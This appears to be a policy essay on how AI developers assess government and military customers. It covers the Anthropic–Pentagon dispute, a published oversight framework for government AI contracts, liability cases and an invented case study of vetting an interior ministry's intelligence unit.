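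The majority also held that any procedural error was harmless, since Anthropic had eventually made its case and failed. Hegseth had skipped the advance notice that the act normally requires by declaring the matter urgent. Anthropic first saw the department's reasons on 19 March, responded, and lost its request for reconsideration on 3 June. In its rehearing petition, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic complains that it got less protection than the law gives alleged foreign terrorist organisations. A prior hearing would at least have let Anthropic answer the department's claims before it lost the contracts.

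CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a law meant to guard against foreign espionage into a means of pressuring contractors. Congress may narrow the law. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an observer's account of a July hearing, mentions language in next year's defence bill that would bar the government from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms. The change would help suppliers most if it covers the 2018 act, the law still keeping Anthropic out.

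### The question about an operation abroad

The department based the designation partly on an inquiry of the kind that due diligence requires. In a supporting memorandum, Michael cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. He wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

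Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. According to press reports that Anthropic itself put into the record, the company raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. It is unclear exactly what the executive asked, or in what tone. The accounts may differ less than they seem to, because a contractor could easily hear "was our model involved?" as an objection, particularly during a dispute over what the model is allowed to do.

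The department's alarm is understandable, because officers who depend on a tool during a raid need to know it will work the next time, and a supplier that asks about the last raid may be deciding whether to support another. But asking was one of the few ways Anthropic could check compliance with its two exceptions on classified networks. In its 2020 guidance, the State Department advised American sellers of surveillance tools to investigate credible complaints about foreign customers, which normally starts with asking questions.

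No court has held that asking such a question makes a supplier a security risk. The D.C. Circuit listed the episode among the department's reasons, but the argument relied mostly on two others, Anthropic's refusal of the contract term and its ability to alter the model. Even so, a company lawyer who reads the opinion will probably advise executives to ask military customers fewer and vaguer questions. This will hurt suppliers of air-gapped systems most, because they have no logs of their own to check instead.

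A developer can reduce the danger by agreeing on the questions before it signs. The contract could require the agency to confirm in writing every three months that it has kept to the use restrictions. It could also name an official on each side to handle follow-up questions and state that asking a question does not by itself affect the service. Regular questions reveal much less about the supplier's intentions than a call to a contractor just after a raid. An agency's refusal of even this arrangement is evidence that it is unwilling to be checked.

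### Who should decide what is lawful

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions. The strongest version of his argument is that voters can remove a president and members of Congress but nobody elected Amodei, so a company that may overrule lawful military choices has power without accountability. Thayer (2026), who filed the only outside brief on the department's side in the D.C. Circuit, makes a careful version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier of mission-critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

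Thayer accepts that a seller may walk away and Lin accepts that a buyer may too, so their dispute is over selling with conditions. Conditions are ordinary in commerce, and a buyer who dislikes them can go elsewhere. But they become more like a veto once the buyer has built its operations around the product and can't replace it quickly. The democratic argument is therefore stronger against a supplier that imposes new limits mid-contract than against one that states them at the start. Anthropic's case was closer to the second kind, because its two restrictions were already in the terms and the department wanted to change them.

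The appeal to elected government also assumes that elected officials made the choice, but they mostly haven't decided whether agencies may buy location data. A company that refuses to help with the practice is currently rejecting an interpretation by agency lawyers, whom voters can't remove, rather than a democratic decision that Congress debated and approved. This makes Anthropic's argument that the law lags behind the technology fairly strong for surveillance.

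This argument is weaker for weapons, where officials have a written directive on autonomy and Congress receives reports about it. Anthropic's better argument there was that Claude wasn't reliable enough. A supplier can say that without claiming authority over the military, just as a manufacturer can decline to certify its engine for a helicopter. The department can reasonably reply that it should judge reliability itself, though the cuts to its testing office weaken that reply.

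A company's belief that the law is out of date is also easy to abuse. A developer whose owner opposed a war or admired the enemy could use the same reasoning to stop a lawful operation. A supplier can guard against this by publishing a few narrow limits in advance and applying them to every government, so customers can plan around them. It should also drop a limit if the reason for it disappears, as Anthropic said it might do with its limit on weapons once models improve.

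The case against letting a developer refuse a government depends heavily on how many alternatives the government has. If four competitors are ready to supply it, the refusal hardly overrides anybody, which makes it easier to justify but also means it achieves less. If the developer has the only model good enough for the job, its refusal might decide whether an operation takes place, and the democratic objection would be much more serious.

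### What happened to the work

The Pentagon found replacements quickly. OpenAI announced its agreement on the day of the deadline, and by June Michael said that the department had moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to other providers. OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini went onto classified networks with minimal disruption, according to Michael, who had reason to make the change sound easy. The department had also required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, so the refusal didn't immediately deprive the military of anything.

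This partly supports the familiar warning that a careful supplier who leaves makes room for a careless one. Google's reported limits are weaker than Anthropic's were, and OpenAI's limits on weapons are too. But OpenAI probably wouldn't have obtained its later wording on bought data if the quarrel with Anthropic had stayed private. OpenAI may also supervise the military's use better than Anthropic could, because it has its own classifiers and cleared staff.

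Anthropic told the court that its refusal could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A smaller developer might not survive such a loss. But a supplier can use the warning that a careless competitor would take its place to justify almost any sale. The warning is most persuasive when the supplier can name something it will do if it stays that its likely replacement would not, such as reading the logs or keeping a right to suspend service.

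### Foreign customers

The democratic argument doesn't extend to a foreign monarchy such as the United Arab Emirates, where voters can't remove the ruler. It does seem to cover elected foreign governments, with uncomfortable results. A supplier that always deferred to them on lawful use would not have objected to Italy's surveillance of activists, and would have had to wait for a court to rule on Poland's surveillance of an opposition campaign.

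The US government has not asked American companies to defer to foreign governments in this way. Its 2020 guidance advised sellers of surveillance tools to keep the right to cut off a foreign agency "in its sole discretion". Hegseth calls much the same power a veto when a company holds it over the Pentagon. One respectable reason to treat the cases differently is that the American military protects American companies, which answer to the same laws. This supports having Congress set the terms of supply, or having the government test in court whether the Defense Production Act reaches this far, but it doesn't show that a company that declines the terms is a saboteur.

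Almost nobody disputes that an American developer may turn down a foreign army, and the army can't use the 2018 act against the developer. The army can write penalties into the contract, as Israel reportedly did in Project Nimbus, or choose another supplier. It can also apply the D.C. Circuit's reasoning. If a company that trains each new version of a model is a security risk to its own government, it is at least as great a risk to a foreign ministry, which also has to worry that Washington will direct the company. Ministries that accept this reasoning will want the model's weights on their own servers.

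## The approaches compared, and one agency assessed step by step

If a ministry will hold a model's weights on its own servers, the developer's one good chance to assess the ministry is before delivery. Arms exporters mostly assess their customers at that stage, while cloud companies have mostly investigated theirs after a complaint.

| | Arms-sale vetting | Cloud contracts | AI developers' policies |
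|---|---|---|---|
| Who is judged | The buyer's state and forces; the single unit under the Leahy laws | The customer, once someone reports misuse | Mostly the use, sometimes the customer's country |
| Threshold for refusal | From "clear risk" (EU) to "actual knowledge" (US) | A breach of the supplier's terms; reportedly none under Nimbus | A forbidden use; no published threshold for an agency |
| Evidence used | Embassies, intelligence, UN bodies, rights groups | Press reports and the supplier's business records | The customer's answers, plus usage data if the developer hosts the model |
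| Who decides | Officials and ministers | Executives | Executives |
| Checks after delivery | Counts and inspections, rarely of use | Reviews after leaks | Monitoring of hosted models, none on air-gapped networks |
| Remedy | Refusing or suspending a licence or aid | Suspending services, if the contract allows it | Blocking outputs or ending service, if the contract allows it |
| Known failure | Allies get exceptions | The customer moves its data to a more compliant supplier | The government replaces the supplier that refuses |

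Only arms-sale vetting has a written threshold for refusing a customer. An EU official who licenses a sale despite a clear risk breaks a rule, even if no court enforces it. An AI developer's policy lists forbidden uses but sets no minimum standard for the agency, so supplying a badly supervised police force usually breaks no rule.

A company also loses revenue when it refuses a customer, so it needs reviewers with no stake in the sale more than a licensing office does.

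Cloud companies and AI developers can have a better remedy than exporters, because they can suspend a service after delivery. A developer therefore has to negotiate the right to suspend, as well as assess the agency.

### The framework Alex Turner drafted for Google

The most detailed published procedure for an AI company is Turner's *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026). Turner, the DeepMind researcher who tried to stop Google's Pentagon deal, wrote the original 25-page proposal in March 2026. According to his *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he sent it on 1 April to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate it, but Turner never received an assessment, and Google signed the deal later that month. Turner resigned and published a version that any company could adopt.

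The framework covers AI supplied to any body that can watch, investigate, detain or use force against people. These bodies range from the Pentagon to a town's police, and include foreign armies, police forces and intelligence services. The framework excludes ordinary cloud storage and computing, so it would not have covered Microsoft's storage of phone calls collected by Unit 8200, though it would have covered AI services used on those calls.

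Standard 1 requires "appropriate human control" over each decision to use force. An identifiable person must form an independent judgement about the particular target, and the system must give that person a real chance to do so. An officer who approves 200 suggested targets an hour satisfies the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons but would almost certainly fail this standard. The standard also applies when the model is only one component of a targeting system. It doesn't restrict logistics, research without live targets, or defences against incoming missiles.

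Standard 2 bans untargeted profiling. The agency may not use the model to produce profiles, risk scores or predictions about individuals from bulk data unless it already has specific facts about each person. Purchased data counts as bulk data. If army analysts asked a model to find possible spies among everyone in a port city, the request would break this standard even if the army had bought the data lawfully. The specific facts can't come from the model's own output, so a person has to find them in another source.

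The agency also needs a judge's approval for each individual who is American or on American soil. Foreigners abroad get less protection. The agency may analyse a named foreigner's data as part of an authorised, lawful operation, and may look for unknown people in a war zone. Turner concedes that the moral case against profiling doesn't depend on nationality.

If a customer insists on "all lawful use", the company would ask for the legal memoranda explaining why the intended uses are lawful. Its general counsel and reviewers with security clearances would read them, and a neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance. The company would then decline any use that is lawful but breaks a standard.

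The framework also limits where a model can run. Work that might involve either standard must stay on the company's cloud, or on the customer's premises with a permanent connection that lets the company monitor and suspend use. An air-gapped customer can get only a model built for one approved task, such as translation, with other abilities removed and a licence that expires after 12 months. The removal need not be perfect, but restoring the abilities should take more effort than it's worth. An agency that wants a general model can download one whose weights are public, which makes this test easier to meet but probably also means that removing the abilities protects fewer people than it appears to.

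A seven-person Review Body would apply all this. The company's chief scientist would appoint at least four members from AI research, two from the teams that work with government customers, and one outside expert, such as a specialist in the law of war. Two or three members would hold top-secret clearances. The two from the customer teams would not review their own teams' contracts.

| Event | Time limit |
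|---|---|
| Review before signing, if a contract might involve either standard | 10 business days, plus up to 10 more |
| Review of other contracts after signing | 15 business days |
| Telling the chief scientist about a contract that breaks a standard | 2 business days |
| The chief scientist's decision to proceed or pass it to the chief executive | 2 business days |
| Leaders' written reasons for overriding a finding | 30 days, or before a new contract goes ahead |
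| Suspending a customer on reasonable suspicion | The company must be able to do it within 72 hours |
| Suspending a customer that obstructs monitoring | 15 days, unless it restores access |
| Assessing all existing contracts | 180 days |

The first deadline is less strict than it looks, because the review period starts only when the Body has complete documents, and the Body defines what counts as complete. But if the reviewers miss the deadline without issuing a hold, the contract may proceed.

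Once a year, the Body reports to all employees who work on the relevant AI. It states how many contracts it reviewed, how many broke a standard, how often leaders went ahead anyway, and how often secrecy prevented a full review. Between reports, employees can ask about the system they work on. If they learn that leaders overrode a finding about it, the company can't require them to keep working on it. Leaders can abolish the Body, but they must give those employees 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings.

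### Where the framework could fail

The Body can't block a contract. Its only real veto is over removing the monitoring and suspension tools. That veto would have conflicted with Google's reported promise to adjust its safety settings on request, if the changes touched those tools. For everything else, Turner relies on leaders not wanting employees to see a high number of overrides. Google's leaders signed the Pentagon deal despite employee protests, so they might well tolerate a high count in an internal report. Still, an override would have required the chief scientist or chief executive to give written reasons, and nobody at Google seems to have had to do that in April.

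A company could strengthen the reviewers' position by having them report to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement in banks and listed firms, where internal auditors report to the board, which approves their plan of work. Turner's reviewers report to the chief scientist. They can send a dispute to a board committee if six of the seven agree, or five for Standard 1, but the committee doesn't have to act, and Turner says he included that provision partly so he could bargain it away.

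He calls the chief scientist the framework's single point of trust, and he had Jeff Dean in mind. Dean had left Google by early August. The framework passes a departing chief scientist's powers to the Body's chair, but if the chief scientist had left before appointing anyone, there would have been no chair.

The findings are also secret. A company lawyer attends the Body's discussions so that the company can claim legal privilege over them and withhold them from plaintiffs. Employees would learn how many findings leaders had overridden, but not whether those findings concerned a late form or a system that picks bombing targets, and the public would learn nothing. The privilege is doubtful, because American courts often reject it when a lawyer merely sits in on a business review. Courts are also reluctant to let a company disclose the helpful parts and withhold the rest, which is roughly how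 Turner hopes to use the findings.

The most likely failure is that the customer refuses to disclose anything. Governments guard their legal memoranda closely, and the secret opinions behind the NSA's wiretapping after 2001 show why a supplier would want to read them. A ministry could also reject every auditor the company suggests. Under the framework, the company should then decline the contract, but its chief executive can override that too. American national-security agencies would have another reason to object, because the White House told them in June to make sure no supplier can disable AI they depend on.

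Unlike Google's and OpenAI's arrangements, Turner addresses what cleared staff may tell their colleagues. Cleared reviewers would write an unclassified summary for the full Body, giving their conclusion and the reasons they can share. Turner argues that the government can't classify this summary because it is the company's own work. A reviewer who could go to prison for sharing too much may still prefer to write very little, even with the outside lawyer the company promises to provide.

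The framework also examines what the agency will do with the model much more closely than how the agency is governed. It doesn't test whether anyone can stop the agency, whether its auditors are independent or whether its leaders obey courts. Both standards apply in the same way to a well-supervised police force and a lawless one. That avoids accusations of political bias, but a written promise of human control is much less reliable when it comes from the lawless force.

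### Proposals that rely less on the company

*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by the research organisation Forethought, starts from the view that companies are badly placed to police governments, partly because contracts often forbid them to retain any data. Forethought is most worried about a commander using military AI to seize power. Coups normally need many people to obey. In South Korea in 2024, several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented something much worse. An AI system that reliably does what its user wants would remove that safeguard, so making models obedient doesn't solve the problem and could make it worse.

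Forethought proposes that agencies log all their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious activity to a body outside the agency, such as the surveillance court or a congressional committee. GAO would get more capacity to audit national-security AI, and staff in secret programmes could take concerns to Congress more easily. Forethought also suggests limits on how much autonomous force one person can command, and rules requiring several people to authorise its use. A supplier can't create most of these safeguards, but it can ask whether a customer has them. One safeguard a developer can put in place alone is training the model not to help overthrow a civilian government, and testing that the training works.

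In a comment on GSA's draft clause, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) gives another reason for fast outside checks. Officials need months to carry out a legally doubtful policy by hand, which gives courts time to stop it. If AI carries out the policy in days, people may lose benefits before a judge has read the complaint.

Toda Peace Institute's *When the guardrails come off* calls for independent, security-cleared technical reviewers to check that a contract's safeguards work on classified systems. It also recommends that developers publish which safeguards each government contract includes and which the company has waived. Public reports would remove the secrecy in Turner's design, and they seem feasible, since OpenAI published parts of its Pentagon agreement within a day. But few companies are likely to publish them voluntarily, because the reports would embarrass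 a company that waives many safeguards.

### Whether victims could sue the developer

Turner also argues that his framework makes commercial sense, because a company with no record of careful review could lose a lawsuit. His main example is *Al Shimari v. CACI*, brought by men who were tortured at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. In 2024 a jury found that CACI, a military contractor, had conspired in the abuse and awarded each of three plaintiffs $14 million. Just Security reports that a divided Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict in March 2026.

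That example no longer supports him. The plaintiffs' remaining claims relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over violations of international law. In June the Supreme Court held in *Cisco v. Doe* that judges may not use the statute to create new human-rights claims. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) explains that plaintiffs can now sue over at most three eighteenth-century wrongs: piracy, violating safe-conducts and infringing ambassadors' rights. The plaintiffs argued that CACI's conduct was much like piracy. In *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), the Fourth Circuit rejected this argument on 28 August, reversed the $42 million judgment and ordered the case dismissed, 18 years after it began.

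Suits under state law are still possible. In *Hencely v. Fluor*, a former soldier sued a contractor over a suicide bombing at a base in Afghanistan, alleging that it had negligently supervised the bomber, who was its employee. The U.S. Supreme Court held in April that federal law didn't block his suit, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the alleged conduct. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) adds that contractors generally keep a defence for things the government told them to do. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026) reports a unanimous ruling that a contractor whose defence is rejected early must wait until the case ends to appeal, which means it may have to go through a trial first.

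Under these rulings, an AI developer whose model the army uses to choose a target can argue that the army made the decision. But if the developer promised to run classifiers and let them lapse, its position looks more like Fluor's, because it broke its own contract. Promising safeguards therefore creates some legal risk, which the developer can reduce by keeping the promise. A file showing that the chief executive overrode a warning could also hurt the developer more in court than having no file. Fear of lawsuits is therefore a fairly weak reason to adopt Turner's framework, and a company should adopt it mainly because it wants to catch abuse.

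### An interior ministry's intelligence unit

The following case is invented. The interior ministry of a mid-sized democracy wants a frontier model for its intelligence unit, which has 120 analysts. The unit holds the contents of phones seized from suspected drug traffickers and buys location and advertising records from data brokers. It wants the model to search both and suggest who belongs to which network.

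The developer starts by identifying the end user. The draft contract names the whole ministry, which also runs the prisons, the border police and a directorate that polices protests. Thirty of the unit's analysts are on loan from that directorate. The developer wouldn't supply the directorate, so it asks what happens to an analyst's login when the loan ends, and nobody at the ministry knows. The contract will have to name the unit, limit each account to one person and require the account to be closed on the day that person leaves.

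Next, the developer ranks the legal limits by who can change them.

| Limit | Who can change it | Seized phones | Purchased records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional right to private correspondence | Two-thirds of parliament | Protects messages | Courts haven't decided |
| Statute requiring a judge's warrant | Parliament | Covers each phone | Doesn't apply |
| Instruction on buying data | The minister, in a day | Doesn't apply | The only clear limit |

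If the developer disregards every safeguard the minister can change alone, the warrant requirement still protects the phones, but no clear limit protects people in the purchased records. The developer therefore treats the phones and the records as two separate requests. The ministry replies, correctly, that buying the records is lawful. Allison-Hope and Levine (2026), in *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’*, argue that accepting that answer everywhere risks widespread violations of international human-rights law, so the developer should also ask whether the surveillance is necessary and proportionate. Mapping a whole city's movements to find a few dozen traffickers is hard to defend as either.

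The country's data-protection authority can order the unit to stop processing data. It did so two years ago, and the unit deleted a database of hotel guests within two months. The developer learns more from that episode than from the authority's formal powers. A parliamentary committee also receives an annual report, but the committee has never changed anything the unit did, so the developer gives its oversight little weight.

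The ministry's inspector has six auditors and answers to the top civil servant, not to the head of the unit. At the developer's request, a ministry employee enters five forbidden searches into a practice account. The auditors find four within nine days. They miss the fifth because the log recorded the analyst's question but not the searches the model ran to answer it. The developer makes a fuller log a condition of supply.

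The leadership's record is decent. Three years ago an analyst searched a seized phone for a journalist's sources, the inspector found out, and prosecutors charged the analyst and a supervisor. The present minister has obeyed both court rulings that went against her. The ministry won't disclose how often judges refuse the unit's warrant requests. The developer counts this against the ministry until the courts supply the figure, which is about 6 per cent.

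The ministry would prefer an air-gapped copy, partly because it fears that the US government could order an American company to cut off its access. The developer offers to put servers in the ministry's building with a permanent connection. The ministry would own the full logs, as Wei and Shu recommend, and the developer would see only its classifiers' flags and the number of searches. The ministry could also keep using an old version of the model for 90 days after an update. These terms don't remove the fear of a cutoff, and a ministry that felt it strongly would buy elsewhere.

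The developer then proposes these terms:

- Analysts attach a warrant number to each search, and the inspector checks a sample against court records every month.
- The unit may not use the model on purchased records.
- If a search turns up someone the warrant doesn't name, the system withholds the name until an analyst records a reason from another source.
- On reasonable evidence of a breach, the developer can suspend the unit within 72 hours. The ministry keeps its data and can reply.
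- The unit confirms in writing every three months that it has kept to the terms.

The third term follows Tillipman's suggestion that contracts include a procedure for handling information that a search produces about people by accident. The unit could still get around the terms by running its purchased records through a different model and entering the result as its other source. The developer would never see this, though the inspector might.

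On these facts, the developer approves the search of seized phones and refuses the work on purchased records. It would repeat the assessment if the ministry got a new minister, the unit got a new head, the inspector left, parliament amended the warrant law, or the developer released a much more capable model.

Suppose instead that the inspector answers to the head of the unit. The warrant law, the courts and the minister are the same, but nobody independent can match the warrant numbers to real warrants. The developer can't either, because a classifier can't distinguish a false number from a real one. The developer should therefore refuse the use on phones too, and tell the ministry that it would reopen the application if the inspector were moved back. Turner's two standards would have stopped the mass search of purchased records, but they would not have exposed this problem.

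If parliament required a judge's order naming each person whose records the unit buys, the developer could reverse its other refusal and let the unit search the records of the people named.

### Why checks after delivery matter

Even careful assessors will misjudge some agencies. Suppose 100 agencies apply and 10 of them would misuse the model. Suppose also that vetting catches 6 of those 10 and wrongly refuses 15 per cent of the other 90. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the actual rates.

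| | Would misuse it | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Refused | 6 | 13.5 | 19.5 |
| Approved | 4 | 76.5 | 80.5 |

About 5 per cent of the approved agencies (4 out of 80.5) would still misuse the model. That is half the original rate, so the vetting was worth doing. But more than two-thirds of the refusals were mistakes, which is a good reason to tell refused agencies what they could change.

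The developer could vet more strictly. If it caught 8 of the 10 but wrongly refused 30 per cent of the rest, it would approve 65 agencies, 2 of which would misuse the model. This would stop two more bad customers than the original vetting but turn away another 13 or 14 good ones. If the developer kept the original vetting and its monitoring later caught half of the four misusers it had approved, two would also remain, but it would not have refused any more agencies at the start.

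Monitoring will also sometimes flag innocent agencies. If it flagged 5 per cent of the 76.5 well-behaved ones, nearly four would come under suspicion alongside the two guilty ones. The developer should therefore start with a narrow suspension that it can lift quickly, and end the contract only when it has better evidence.

Even perfect vetting would also miss an agency that changes after it passes. If 4 per cent of the well-behaved agencies began misusing the model within a year, perhaps under a new minister, that would add about three, bringing the total to about seven, or almost 9 per cent of the customers the developer approved. If all seven ran the model on air-gapped networks, they would probably keep using it until an inspector, a court or a journalist exposed them.
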